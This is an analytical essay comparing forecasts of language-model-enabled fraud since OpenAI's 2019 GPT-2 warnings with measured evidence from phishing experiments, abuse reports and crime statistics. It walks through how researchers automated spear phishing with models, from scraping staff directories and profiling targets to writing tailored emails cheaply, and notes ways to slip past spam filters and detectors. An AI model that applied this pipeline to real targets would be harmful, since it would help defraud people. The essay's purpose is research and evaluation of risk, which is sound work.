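# Forecasts of language-model fraud compared with what was measured, 2019 to 2026

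## How fraud with machine-written text is forecast and measured

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large amount of existing text. Fraud also relies largely on text, such as fake emails from a bank, fake invoices from a supplier, or weeks of affectionate messages from a stranger. This led to early predictions that language models would make fraud cheaper, more convincing and more common, starting with OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 in 2019, more than three years before the company released ChatGPT. Governments, consultancies and firms that sell email security have since made predictions too. Researchers have sent test emails to thousands of people, and police have continued to count crimes. Comparing the predictions with these measurements takes care because "AI fraud" includes several different crimes, and each measurement covers only part of any one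 of them.

### The frauds

Phishing is sending a message that falsely appears to come from a trusted sender in order to get a click, a password or money. For example, an employee might get an email that appears to come from the IT department, warns that her password expires today and links to a copy of the login page. Definitions vary, so two figures for "phishing" may count different things. One of the definitions that NIST, the US standards institute, lists covers only email and websites, while the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) also counts text messages and phone calls.

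Spear phishing is phishing written for one recipient, using facts about that person. For example, a hydrologist whose university page lists a new paper on river sediment might receive an invitation to present that paper at a conference, with a registration link.

In business email compromise (BEC), a criminal poses as a business contact, or takes over the contact's account, to redirect a payment. In one scenario from the FBI's *Business E-mail Compromise*, the fraudster claims to be a lawyer handling a confidential matter and presses an employee to send money quickly, often just before the close of business. Such a message may contain only a request and no link.

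A romance-baiting investment scam builds a relationship over weeks of chat and then steers the victim into a fake investment. For example, a man answers a text that seems meant for someone else and chats daily with the sender for a month. He puts $2,000 into a trading app she recommends, sees a fake balance grow, and adds his savings. When he tries to withdraw, the app demands taxes and fees, and then the scammers disappear. The older name for this scam is "pig butchering", which INTERPOL's *Words matter* argues for dropping because criminals coined it and it demeans victims.

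### From the target to the money

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) automated a spear-phishing campaign against staff at a German university, with the university's approval. Their procedure illustrates the early steps of a fraud.

A criminal first has to choose targets. The researchers scraped email addresses from staff directories, guessed more by combining common names, and found public information about 4,010 of the university's 7,741 employees. They searched the web for each of these employees' email addresses and downloaded the top five pages. One language model picked out whatever concerned the employee and another condensed it into a short profile, which is tedious clerical work that models do well enough.

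A model then matched each profile with a plausible invented sender and wrote the email. The whole run cost about $120, or three cents an email, and took about 45 seconds per email on one rented processor. A security researcher needed seven minutes to do each one by hand, though the researcher's emails drew more clicks. Uplift is the extra success, speed or scale that an attacker gains from a tool, compared with working without it. This run showed a clear uplift on cost.

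Fluency and translation should also help, especially criminals who write English badly. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), an analysis of real malicious email by a security company and university researchers, describes the machine-written messages as more formal and grammatical than the human ones, but no more urgent. The researchers inferred that attackers mainly use AI to polish their emails, not to change their tactics. Personalisation may help more than polish. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) attributes the advantage of its machine-written emails mainly to details from the target's social media, but it relied on scores from language models and did not measure clicks. Czybik and colleagues did count clicks, and found that a generic email written by a model did no better than a generic email written by a person, while the personalised emails did more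 than twice as well as either.

The message then has to get past the spam filter, which can weigh the wording, the sender's domain, the server's history and the link. A model can write many versions of one email, but better wording doesn't repair a server's bad reputation. Barracuda found sets of near-identical messages that looked like tests of which version got through.

The recipient then clicks, replies or does neither. In ordinary phishing, little conversation follows the click. In business email compromise (BEC), a reply may begin a conversation, and in romance baiting, scammers spend most of their effort on conversation. A language model can keep up many of these chats at once, at any hour and in the victim's language, which a better template cannot do. According to the FBI, investment scammers already use AI to generate thousands of conversations that each look different to the recipient.

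Text becomes less useful to fraudsters at the payment stage. A convincing message may still help get a victim through the transfer, but the quality of an email hardly matters if the accounts department always phones the supplier before changing bank details.

Last, the criminal has to move the money somewhere the bank cannot retrieve it, which can be the hardest step. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why for US bank accounts. US banks must refund customers whose passwords thieves have used, so they make sure they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password. The thief gets round this with a money mule, someone who receives the stolen money and passes it on, often believing this is a real job. For example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires the other $8,100 abroad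 in cash. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who is left with a loss equal to the thief's $8,100 gain.

Bank fraud may be limited by a shortage of mules, the people who move the stolen money, rather than by a shortage of passwords. Florêncio and Herley point out that stolen bank credentials were offered for 5% of the account balance or less, which would be odd if the accounts were easy to empty. They also cite an industry estimate of as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each available mule. This weakens any forecast that assumes better phishing emails will lead to bigger losses. If criminals already hold more passwords than they can use, a tool that doubles the number they collect may add almost nothing to the money they steal.

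It is less clear how far the argument applies to fraud in 2026, because it covered only stolen passwords and US consumer accounts. In BEC and romance baiting, the victim sends the money willingly, and cryptocurrency and instant payments leave little time to recall it. *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2026), from FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, describes schemes that include laundering from the start, through mule networks, accounts in other people's names and a trade in bank accounts. The bottleneck has probably eased since 2011. Fraudsters still need people with bank accounts to act as mules, though a language model can write the fake job advertisements that recruit them.

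### The evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on the forecasts, and they cover different stretches of this chain.

Experiments on people cover the steps from writing a message to the recipient's click. Researchers send test messages and record the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link. These experiments can compare machine-written with human-written text under the same conditions, but the conditions are artificial. Czybik and colleagues had the university's spam filter let their emails through, though this may have made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in a separate check. They also had to warn staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rate. They wrote the personalised emails with small models that run on a single machine, weaker than what a well-equipped criminal could use. No recipient lost a password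 or money. Even a well-run experiment of this sort cannot show how many criminals are doing the same thing.

Estimates of AI share, the fraction of malicious messages whose text was written by a language model, are meant to fill that gap. Nobody knows for certain who wrote a given email, so Barracuda and its partners assumed that people wrote almost everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They counted any older email their detector flagged as a false alarm, which gave them an error rate for interpreting later results. They estimated that by April 2025 the AI share was 51% for spam and 14% for BEC.

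These figures cover only how the messages were written, not any later step in a fraud. Spam also includes a lot of advertising that isn't fraudulent. And a rising AI share doesn't necessarily mean that more emails are being sent. If criminals send a thousand emails a day, all written by hand, and later send a thousand a day with half written by a model, the AI share rises from zero to 50% while the total stays the same.

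AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish abuse reports about users they caught misusing their models. The reports cover the preparation and the writing, and they can show what the criminal asked the model to do, which can only be guessed from the other evidence. They miss users the companies did not catch and criminals who use something else, such as a model they have downloaded and run privately. Czybik and colleagues assumed an attacker of this kind. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the generic email and to invent training examples for their own model, but they profiled every target and wrote every personalised email with models they ran privately, so no AI company could see that work. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they seldom learn whether a victim paid.

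Crime statistics measure fraud after the money has gone. The main US source is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3, which collects complaints from the public. Since many victims never complain, its totals are incomplete, and FATF calls the full cost of fraud "impossible to quantify". The larger problem is that the statistics don't reliably show whether machine-written text played a part. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions artificial intelligence. The label can therefore cover fraud that involved no machine-written text, such as a fake "AI trading robot" scheme in which a person typed every message. It can also miss fraud that did, because a victim who never realized that a machine wrote an email has no reason to mention AI.

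In 2025 the FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise (BEC) and labelled 135 of them, about 0.5%, as AI related. Barracuda estimated that 14% of BEC emails in April of that year were AI-generated. Both figures can be correct, because Barracuda's is a share of attempts, judged by their wording, while the FBI's is a share of reported crimes, judged by what the victim noticed. The choice of figure can therefore make AI's effect on BEC look large or negligible.

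### Scoring a forecast

The statement "language models could be used for phishing" is true, but it cannot be scored as it stands because no count of emails or losses could show it to be wrong. It would be true even if only one criminal had ever tried it. It may still be a sensible warning, and a company deciding whether to release a model might do well to heed it.

A resolvable forecast has a date, a quantity and a data source that can show whether it was right. An invented example is "By April 2027, Barracuda's detector will class at least 30% of BEC emails as machine-written." If the forecaster adds a probability, such as 80%, readers can also ask whether that confidence was justified.

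Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the predictions come true. If a forecaster makes ten predictions at 80% and eight come true, the forecaster is well calibrated, at least on that small sample. The Brier score of a prediction is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A prediction made at 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it comes true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. The average over the ten predictions is 0.16 if eight come true and 0.40 if only four do. A score of 0.40 is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering "50%" every time.

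Calibration can only be judged across a set of forecasts. One failed prediction at 80% does not show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, since one in five such predictions should fail. A forecast without a probability cannot be given a Brier score unless someone else supplies the probability, and the score then partly reflects that person's judgment.

Even a vague forecast has some content, though, and five questions help to get at it.

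1. Direction: did things move the way the forecaster said? This is a low bar. Reported losses from internet crime were climbing well before ChatGPT, so "more fraud" was a safe bet with or without AI.
2. Timing: did it happen by the date given? A forecast with no date can always claim to be early.
3. Size: was the change as large as predicted, and measured from what starting point? "Ten times as much" means little if the starting figure was close to zero.
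4. Mechanism: did it come about in the way described? A rise in scams that use cloned voices does not vindicate someone who predicted flawless phishing emails.
5. Cause: would it have happened without AI? The FBI's *Business Email Compromise*, an announcement with figures up to 2021, reports that actual and attempted losses from BEC rose 65% between July 2019 and December 2021, and attributes part of the rise to the pandemic, which had pushed everyday business online. Someone who predicted in 2019 that language models would drive up BEC losses within three years would have got the direction and the timing right, and would still have had no evidence that a language model was responsible.

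## OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 in 2019

Before OpenAI warned in 2019 that GPT-2 might help phishers, two security researchers had built a program that wrote phishing messages by itself and had tested it on real people. Then, in 2018, OpenAI staff and others published a long report on how they expected AI to be misused.

### Before GPT-2

In 2016 Seymour and Tully, two data scientists at the security company ZeroFOX, described SNAP_R, a program that writes phishing tweets for chosen Twitter users (*Weaponizing data science for social engineering*). It starts from a list of usernames and keeps the people who seem easy to fool or valuable as targets, based on details such as job title and popularity. For each target it picks a word the person often uses, writes a tweet around it, adds a shortened link, and posts the tweet in the hour when the person is usually most active.

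The two text generators were crude. One was a Markov model, which chooses each word based only on the word before it. The other was a small neural network that could also use earlier words in the sentence. Twitter suited them because its users tolerated broken English and the 140-character limit gave the generators fewer chances to make mistakes. Email was harder. Seymour and Tully mention an earlier program, Honey-Phish, that used a Markov model to write emails to phishers and got two responses from 41 emails.

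In tests on 90 users, SNAP_R had a success rate of "between 30% and 66%", or 27 to 59 people. Seymour and Tully do not explain the wide range. They compare it with 5–14% for bulk phishing and 45% for manual spear phishing, but those rates come from other researchers' studies, with different people and different kinds of message. SNAP_R also chose targets it rated as promising, so this selection may have contributed as much to a high click rate as the writing did. The test showed that automated spear phishing could work on a forgiving platform, but not that the program wrote more effective messages than a person would have.

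Computerworld reported that Seymour and Tully had built a defect into the tool to hinder criminals and had said they could remove it for verified security researchers, so developers had also partly withheld a phishing tool before 2019. McGill University's *The New Spam* (2016), a short news item, said there was no reason yet to think criminals were using a similar system. Seymour and Tully did not predict that criminals would. In a later paper on the same approach, *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (2018), they say they aimed to find out what an adversary might be able to do.

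In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues made predictions about phishing, citing SNAP_R as a troubling proof of concept. The 26 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, and included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Bulk phishing takes little work but rarely succeeds, they argued, while spear phishing works better but takes skilled labour, because someone has to find a worthwhile target, research that person's contacts and write something plausible. They inferred that if software did the research and writing, more people might take up spear phishing, attackers might no longer need to speak the target's language, and "mass spear phishing" might become feasible.

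"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" makes stronger claims in its executive summary than in its body. The body says these attacks "could" or "might" happen if someone can automate the work, while the summary says AI "will alleviate the existing tradeoff between the scale and efficacy of attacks". A weaker and much shorter claim is that, as AI develops, "convincing chatbots may elicit human trust by engaging people in longer dialogues", and may eventually pose as someone else on video. That anticipates how a language model could help with a romance-baiting scam, though the sentence does not mention romance, investments or money.

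Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, meaning by February 2023. They warned that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts", since some might prove impossible in five years and others might be possible but never happen. They gave one measurable example of the trend they expected, a rise in spear phishing relative to other phishing, but did not specify the date or data source needed to resolve it as a forecast.

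Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but they cited a survey of people at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. That figure is the share of respondents who expected this, not a probability. Some of them may have been nearly certain, while others thought it only slightly more likely than not. Their prediction would also have been hard to check a year later because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell from a phishing campaign whether AI or people did the work.

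### A model released in stages

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Given an opening sentence, it could continue coherently for a page or more, but only about half its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable. It sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

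OpenAI listed four malicious uses. The two that bear directly on fraud were to "automate the production of spam/phishing content" and to "impersonate others online". The other two were to produce misleading news articles and abusive or fake social media posts. OpenAI introduced the list with "We can also imagine" and gave no date, probability or quantity for any of them. It then announced that it would release only a much smaller version of the model. It called this decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

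Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the technology might be mature enough for propagandists to use within "one or two years". Datanami (2019) had reported the remark by 15 February, so the two years ended in February 2021. The remark was about propaganda, so it would be unfair to score it as a forecast about fraud.

OpenAI published the four versions over nine months.

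| Month in 2019 | Largest version available to everyone | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The announcement and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, and a first attempt at a detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on misuse and other social effects |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

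(The early announcements give the two smallest versions as 117 million and 345 million. They are the same models.)

In May OpenAI called this procedure "staged release". It meant publishing successively larger versions of a model over time while watching for misuse, so that the developer would learn if people were abusing a weaker model before releasing a stronger one. OpenAI judged the May model riskier than the February one but "substantially lower" in risk than the full version. It also thought many others could already train a model as good as the May one. It gave selected outside researchers early access to the larger versions.

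### Looking for misuse

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) divides the people OpenAI worried might misuse language models into three tiers. The lowest tier is people with little skill or money, who may have a political motive or may just be curious. The middle tier is people who can program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam. The top tier is "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled and well-funded groups, often backed by a state, that pursue a target over a long period. Money could motivate people in any tier. A competent phishing gang would probably belong in the middle tier, although Solaiman and colleagues mention "sophisticated criminal groups" together with nation states as people they would struggle to observe.

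The monitoring consisted largely of reading public posts. The team followed websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, and consulted security experts and defence and intelligence officials. Those forums are a sensible place to look for propagandists, but someone planning invoice fraud has less reason to post there.

The team found people discussing misuse, including the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues attribute the initial interest to press coverage of the February announcement. The people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the team found no sign that they had written code or documentation for spam or phishing. The team also knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

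Solaiman and colleagues expressed likelihood in words rather than numbers. They saw "minimal immediate risk" that someone in the middle tier would finish a working malicious application. They considered the top tier the most likely to have both the means and the motive, but the hardest to monitor. By November they had concluded that threats from less skilled people were "not as immediate as we previously thought". This shows that OpenAI had expected such threats sooner, although it had not indicated how soon in its February announcement.

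OpenAI also explained what was limiting misuse. A spammer still needed a person to check GPT-2's output, because the model could not reliably produce convincing template messages. OpenAI reasoned that this difficulty gave someone an incentive to build a public service that generated text at scale. It compared such a service to the DeepFakes app, which had let people with no particular skill make fake videos, and called it "a substantial threat but hard to predict exactly when it might occur". This is the closest the GPT-2 documents come to a proper forecast about fraud, since it identifies an obstacle and describes how the obstacle might disappear, although it gives no date.

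### The November findings

When it released the full model in November, OpenAI cited several findings to support the decision. One was a set of credibility scores from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. They gave each of the three larger versions the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and had each write 300 stories from it. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain converted the sum of the three ratings to a scale from 1 to 10.

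The 355-million version averaged 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91, which is about three out of four on each question. The middle version was clearly better than the small one, but the difference between the middle and full versions was not statistically significant. OpenAI took this as a reason to publish, since the full model seemed to add little to what anyone could already download. That was reasonable, though Kreps and McCain thought the difference would probably become significant with more readers, but would still be small.

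The survey is weaker evidence about fraud, because participants only read a news story, and nobody asked them to click on anything, reveal a password or send money. Some of GPT-2's faults may also matter less in a phishing email. Readers complained that the stories contradicted themselves, and one story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. A three-sentence email about an expired password has less room for such errors. But the email has to get particular facts right, such as the employer's name or the invoice number, and a survey about a cargo ship story cannot show whether GPT-2 could do that.

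OpenAI also reported that its new detector caught about 95% of text written by the full model, but did not think this was good enough for the detector to be used alone. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose 100 of 10,000 emails are machine-written, and the detector catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones. It then flags 495 human-written emails, so only about one flag in six is correct. A criminal could make detection harder by training the model further on examples of the text he wanted. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies did this with extremist writing, and in a small test an existing detector was much less accurate on the resulting text.

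### What nine months of watching can show

OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", the finding most directly relevant to its February warnings. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the monitoring was to detect misuse. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals are using GPT-2 for phishing. If the monitoring had a 90% chance of detecting such use, finding nothing should lower their estimate to about 9%. If it had only a 20% chance, their estimate should fall to about 44%.

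Both figures are invented, but each fits a different kind of misuse. A craze among amateurs who swapped tips and code in public would have been hard to miss, so the lack of reports is good evidence that none occurred. A gang that downloaded the model and kept quiet would have been nearly invisible, because OpenAI could not see what people did with copies on their own machines. OpenAI wrote that it could not be aware of all threats. Users of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, had to go through OpenAI's own service, and in 2022 the company published an account of the misuse it had seen there.

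Even with better monitoring, the nine months from February to November would mostly have tested whether criminals would take up the weaker models. The February warnings were mainly a reason to hold back the full model, which OpenAI did not publish until November, in the same announcement that reported no misuse. Until May the public had only the smallest version, and until August nothing larger than the 355-million-parameter version. The February warning about phishing also had no deadline, so someone who still believed it in November could say that it was too early to judge.

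### The argument over withholding

Many AI researchers disliked the decision. Clark later sorted their complaints into three groups: that OpenAI was advertising a trinket, that it had broken with academic norms and the openness implied by its name, and that its staff were clueless young people making claims about a world they did not understand. The advertising charge had some basis. Matt Gardner, a researcher, complained in a tweet reproduced by The Next Web that journalists had seen the large model before its release while no researcher he knew of had. If OpenAI really did not know how dangerous the model was, outside researchers might have helped it find out.

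Clark replied at the time, also on Twitter, that the company wanted to start a conversation about this. He asked how anyone should assess the risk of something whose abilities can only be discovered by testing, and who should do the assessing. Those are fair questions, but they don't explain why the company went to journalists first.

The critics could also point out that withholding a model may not stop others from building one like it. A student at the Technical University of Munich and a group of students at Brown University each replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was still releasing it in stages. The Munich student decided not to publish, but the Brown group published its version, partly to show that replication was feasible. A determined criminal organisation could presumably have hired someone to replicate the model too.

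OpenAI's defenders can reply that the company could take a precaution without predicting harm, just as people fasten seat belts without predicting a crash. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a nine-month delay deprives honest users of 1 unit of benefit, and that immediate release carries a 5% chance of harm worth 100 units. The delay then prevents an expected 5 units of harm for the loss of 1 unit of benefit, so it is worthwhile even though immediate release would have done no harm 19 times out of 20. Waiting is also easier to reverse, because a company can still publish a model it has held back but cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

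This reply seems right, so the quiet nine months do not show that OpenAI was foolish to wait. But the objection about replication remains. If other people will publish a similar model anyway, the delay might prevent only a tenth of the harm, or 0.5 units, which is too little to outweigh its drawbacks. Also, if the warning was only a precaution, OpenAI cannot later claim credit for it as a successful prediction. Even a precaution rests on some estimate of how likely the harm is, and OpenAI did not give one.

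### Clark's verdict five years later

Clark, who had by then moved to Anthropic, revisited the episode in his newsletter *Import AI* in mid-2024. On whether the malicious uses OpenAI listed had come about, he wrote: "Absolutely – everything we listed here happened". But he said they mostly happened with much better models that came out much later. They were further away than OpenAI had thought and, at least up to 2024, less significant. The most disruptive use he could point to, people churning out low-grade web content to make money, was not on OpenAI's list.

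He thinks forecasts of AI risk that rest on a good understanding of the technology will come true at some point, but "we have a poor record" of judging when, at what scale and how severely. His explanation is that OpenAI had asked what an evil version of itself would do with GPT-2, when very few organisations are as skilled or as well equipped as OpenAI, and most of the people who might misuse a model had to wait until it was easy to use. The annoying and disruptive uses grew as simple interfaces such as ChatGPT became available.

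Clark also concedes that OpenAI should have run more experiments. It compared machine-written news with real news, which he thinks helped to ground the discussion, but it had no experiment behind its warning that models could be used to "impersonate others online". He suspects that withholding GPT-2 backfired, because some people built rival models partly to prove OpenAI wrong, though it's hard to see how anyone could test this. Withholding could not have worked for long in any case, because the cost of training such a model was falling fast. Clark roughly estimates that it was $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, a short post about Clark's essay, puts the later cost at around $20.

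Clark's essay deserves some weight because he is criticising his own work. But it is one participant's recollection, and he gives no figures for how much phishing language models had written by 2024 or how much money that phishing had made. His statement that everything on the list happened would be true even if each kind of misuse had occurred only once.

### Scoring the warnings

OpenAI was right about the direction of change. Barracuda estimates that language models were writing about half of all spam by 2025. The 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues also holds up, at least on what is technically possible. Czybik and colleagues ran a cheap, automated campaign that followed much the same steps as SNAP_R. This was the mass spear phishing the report described, although researchers carried it out, not criminals. The AI share of spam doesn't show whether real gangs have shifted from bulk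 phishing to spear phishing, which was the trend the report named.

The timing is harder to judge. The February list has no dates, so it cannot strictly be called late, but OpenAI acted as though the danger was close. Solaiman and colleagues in November 2019 and Clark in 2024 both acknowledge that it was further off than they had believed. The 2018 report was more accurate on timing. It gave a five-year window for what would be technically plausible, and ChatGPT, which could write a tailored email in many languages and keep up a conversation, came out in November 2022, about three months before the window closed. Brundage and colleagues set no date by which criminals would be using these capabilities.

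OpenAI did not predict how much phishing there would be or how much money would be lost, so there is little basis for judging the size of the effects against its warnings. Clark's view is that the effects were smaller than expected, but OpenAI never put that expectation into numbers.

OpenAI was partly right in February about how misuse would happen, when it expected models to make deceptive text cheaper to produce. The November report improved on this by predicting that misuse would spread once somebody offered an easy public service. Clark's account of what happened agrees with that prediction, and OpenAI did more than any other company to make it come true. Criminals can also run a model privately, as Czybik and colleagues did, which is closer to what OpenAI had in mind in February.

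None of the 2019 evidence connects GPT-2 to any fraud. Later models have written phishing emails, but this does not show that the models caused the victims' losses, because the victims might also have lost money to emails written by people.

The February warning gave neither a probability nor a date, so any Brier score for it depends on what we assume for both. Suppose we read its tone as 90% confidence that criminals would use language models for phishing. If we assume it meant "by 2025", the forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, which is excellent. If we assume it meant "by the end of 2019", and take the lack of evidence to mean that nobody had done so by then, it scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, which is very poor.

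## Phishing experiments on people, 2023 to 2026

Forecasts of AI-written fraud assume that people will fall for machine-written text. OpenAI had not tested this with phishing emails before its 2019 warning, and Seymour and Tully had tested it only with tweets. Since 2023, researchers have sent machine-written emails to several groups of people and counted the clicks.

The forecasts could come true even if models write phishing emails no better than people do. A model that writes about as well for a few cents makes phishing cheaper, and that may be enough to make it more common. The experimental results depend heavily on which emails the model's are compared with, and these have ranged from recycled spam to emails written by phishing specialists.

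### Starbucks gift cards

For *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues recruited 112 people around Harvard and told them to expect targeted marketing emails, without mentioning phishing. Each person then got one of four versions, chosen at random, of an email offering a $25 Starbucks gift card.

The control group got an old phishing email about Starbucks the researchers had found online. A second group got an email that GPT-4 wrote from a one-sentence request. A third group got an email the researchers wrote by hand using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive message look credible, relevant and normal. The fourth group got an email written by GPT-4, which the researchers steered with the same rules. Anyone who did not click got the same email again three days later.

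| Version | Click rate, everyone | Click rate, active participants only |
|---|---|---|
| Old phishing email | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| Written by hand with the V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 steered with the V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

Each version has two rates because only 77 of the 112 people answered the follow-up message, and some of the others may never have opened their inbox. The higher rate leaves out anyone who neither clicked nor answered. It overstates how well the emails worked, because it keeps everyone who clicked but drops some people who saw the email and ignored it. The gap between the two rates is widest for the fourth version, where nearly half the group must have neither clicked nor answered.

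On either count the hand-written email easily beat GPT-4 working alone. But the comparison did not test writing alone, because the researchers gave their own email a logo and addressed it to Harvard students, while GPT-4's email did not name the university. They also tested only one email of each kind, so a different prompt to GPT-4 might have changed the result.

### The 54% result

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues automated much more of the work. They recruited 101 people, mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, and asked for each person's affiliation and field. GPT-4o then searched the web for each person and compiled a profile, which was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the profiles to write each person an individual email.

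The control email had a click rate of 12%, compared with 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. Each group had 24 to 26 people, so these rates correspond to 3, 13, 14 and 14 clicks. The checkers changed the wording of about half the emails, usually by only one or a few words.

With so few people, chance can change the measured click rate a lot. The standard 95% margin of error for a click rate p among n people is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 54% among 25 people, the margin is about 20 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%.

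The margin for the difference between two such groups is even larger, about 28 percentage points. Heiding and colleagues describe the automated emails as "on par" with the experts' email, but the result is also consistent with the automated emails doing 25 points worse or better. The 42-point difference between the automated emails and the control email is much more certain, with a margin of about 23 points.

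The expert emails were all the same message, which the researchers wrote themselves and sent to everyone in the group. It came from a supposed researcher at a top university and offered places on a cross-disciplinary project, with a deadline. This suited a group of students and academics, and Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably do badly with a more mixed audience.

A formatting mistake also turned the last part of the email into one long link in 11 of the 24 copies. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended. These numbers are too small to show that the mistake increased clicks. If it did, 54% overstates the click rate the experts' email would normally have had.

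The researchers made the control email from spam in their own inboxes, toning it down until ordinary mail programs accepted it. It advertised a research workshop that charged a fee. It differed from the AI emails in subject, quality and lack of personal detail, so the experiment cannot show how much each difference mattered.

Models improved between the two experiments, but the click rates cannot show by how much, because the second experiment used a different offer, different people and much more research on each target. The click rate for AI-generated emails rose from 30–44% to 54% in about a year. Over the same period, the rate for human-designed emails fell from 69–79% to 54%, though phishing experts presumably did not get worse.

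### How "54% against 12%" spread

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) first reported the figures in a preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They wrote in the abstract that the automated emails performed on par with human experts and "350% better than the control group". The 350% is the 42-point difference divided by the control group's 12%.

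The second comparison is more striking and was repeated more widely. Microsoft's 2025 *Digital Defense Report* repeated its figures, 54% and 12%. They accurately compare emails that AI had tailored to their recipients with one ordinary phishing email. Some retellings wrongly present them as a comparison between AI and human writers. This is wrong because human experts in the same experiment also scored 54%.

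The 12% figure is for the control email, which was old-fashioned spam, but readers who have not seen the experts' result can easily mistake it for the rate for human-written phishing. Comparing it with the AI result mostly measures the benefit of a well-aimed email over a poor one. AI can produce well-aimed emails cheaply, but that is a claim about cost and needs different evidence.

The 2026 journal article reports results from the same 101 people as the preprint, so citing both as separate confirmations counts one experiment twice.

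### A German university's staff

Czybik and colleagues studied a far larger group, 7,741 staff at a university in Braunschweig. They reported click rates of 4.1% for a generic email written by a person, 3.7% for a generic email written by a model, 10.0% for emails personalised by models and 24.2% for emails personalised by a person.

The researchers calculated the 10.0% click rate from emails sent, but the other three rates from emails that arrived. They sent 3,310 personalised machine-written emails, of which 3,177 arrived, and 330 people clicked. Dividing by the emails that arrived gives 10.4%, so the slip slightly understates how well the models did.

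A more serious problem is that the generic and personalised emails went to different kinds of people. The 3,731 staff about whom nothing was public received only generic emails, because there was nothing to base a personalised one on. They made up most of the generic groups, and they may have been unusual in other ways. About a sixth of the emails to them never arrived, compared with 4% of the personalised ones, which suggests that more of their accounts were out of use.

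Czybik and colleagues randomly picked 600 people from those with public information and sent them the generic emails too. They also grouped people by how much the models had found about them. Pooling the results of the two generic emails gives a fairer comparison.

| Public information about the recipient | Clicks on generic emails | Clicks on emails personalised by models |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) |
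| Medium | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) |
| Much | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) |
| All | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) |

According to the abstract, personalisation by models "almost triples" the click rate. Among people with public information, the rate slightly less than doubled. That increase of 4.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about two, is still very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers' exact figure, 2.74 times, matches the click rate for all personalised emails, including the hundred that a person wrote, divided by the rate for all generic ones.

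The emails also differed in topic. The human-written generic email asked people to change their password for a file-sharing service, and closely resembled messages from the university's earlier phishing exercises. The machine-written generic email invited them to take a survey about internal communications. The personalised emails were mostly about conferences, collaborations and seminars. An academic may find a conference more tempting than a password reset even if the invitation contains nothing personal. No group received a generic conference invitation, which would have helped to separate the effect of topic from that of personalisation.

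The advance warning, which told staff to delete anything suspicious, may also have reduced the effectiveness of the generic human-written email most, because people watching for phishing are likely to think first of password resets. This may have made personalisation look better than it is.

The exemption from the spam filter is less of a worry here, since it covered all the emails.

The 24.2% click rate comes from one senior researcher who specialises in phishing and wrote to 100 randomly chosen staff. The researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing, with the same information and invented senders as the models. Staff clicked on 24 of the 99 delivered emails. The margin of error is about eight points, so the expert clearly beat the models' 10.4%. But this is weak evidence about human phishers in general, because another specialist might have done better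 or worse, and most criminals are probably not specialists.

The expert's score also shows that the same few facts could support a much more effective email than the models wrote, so stronger models might do better.

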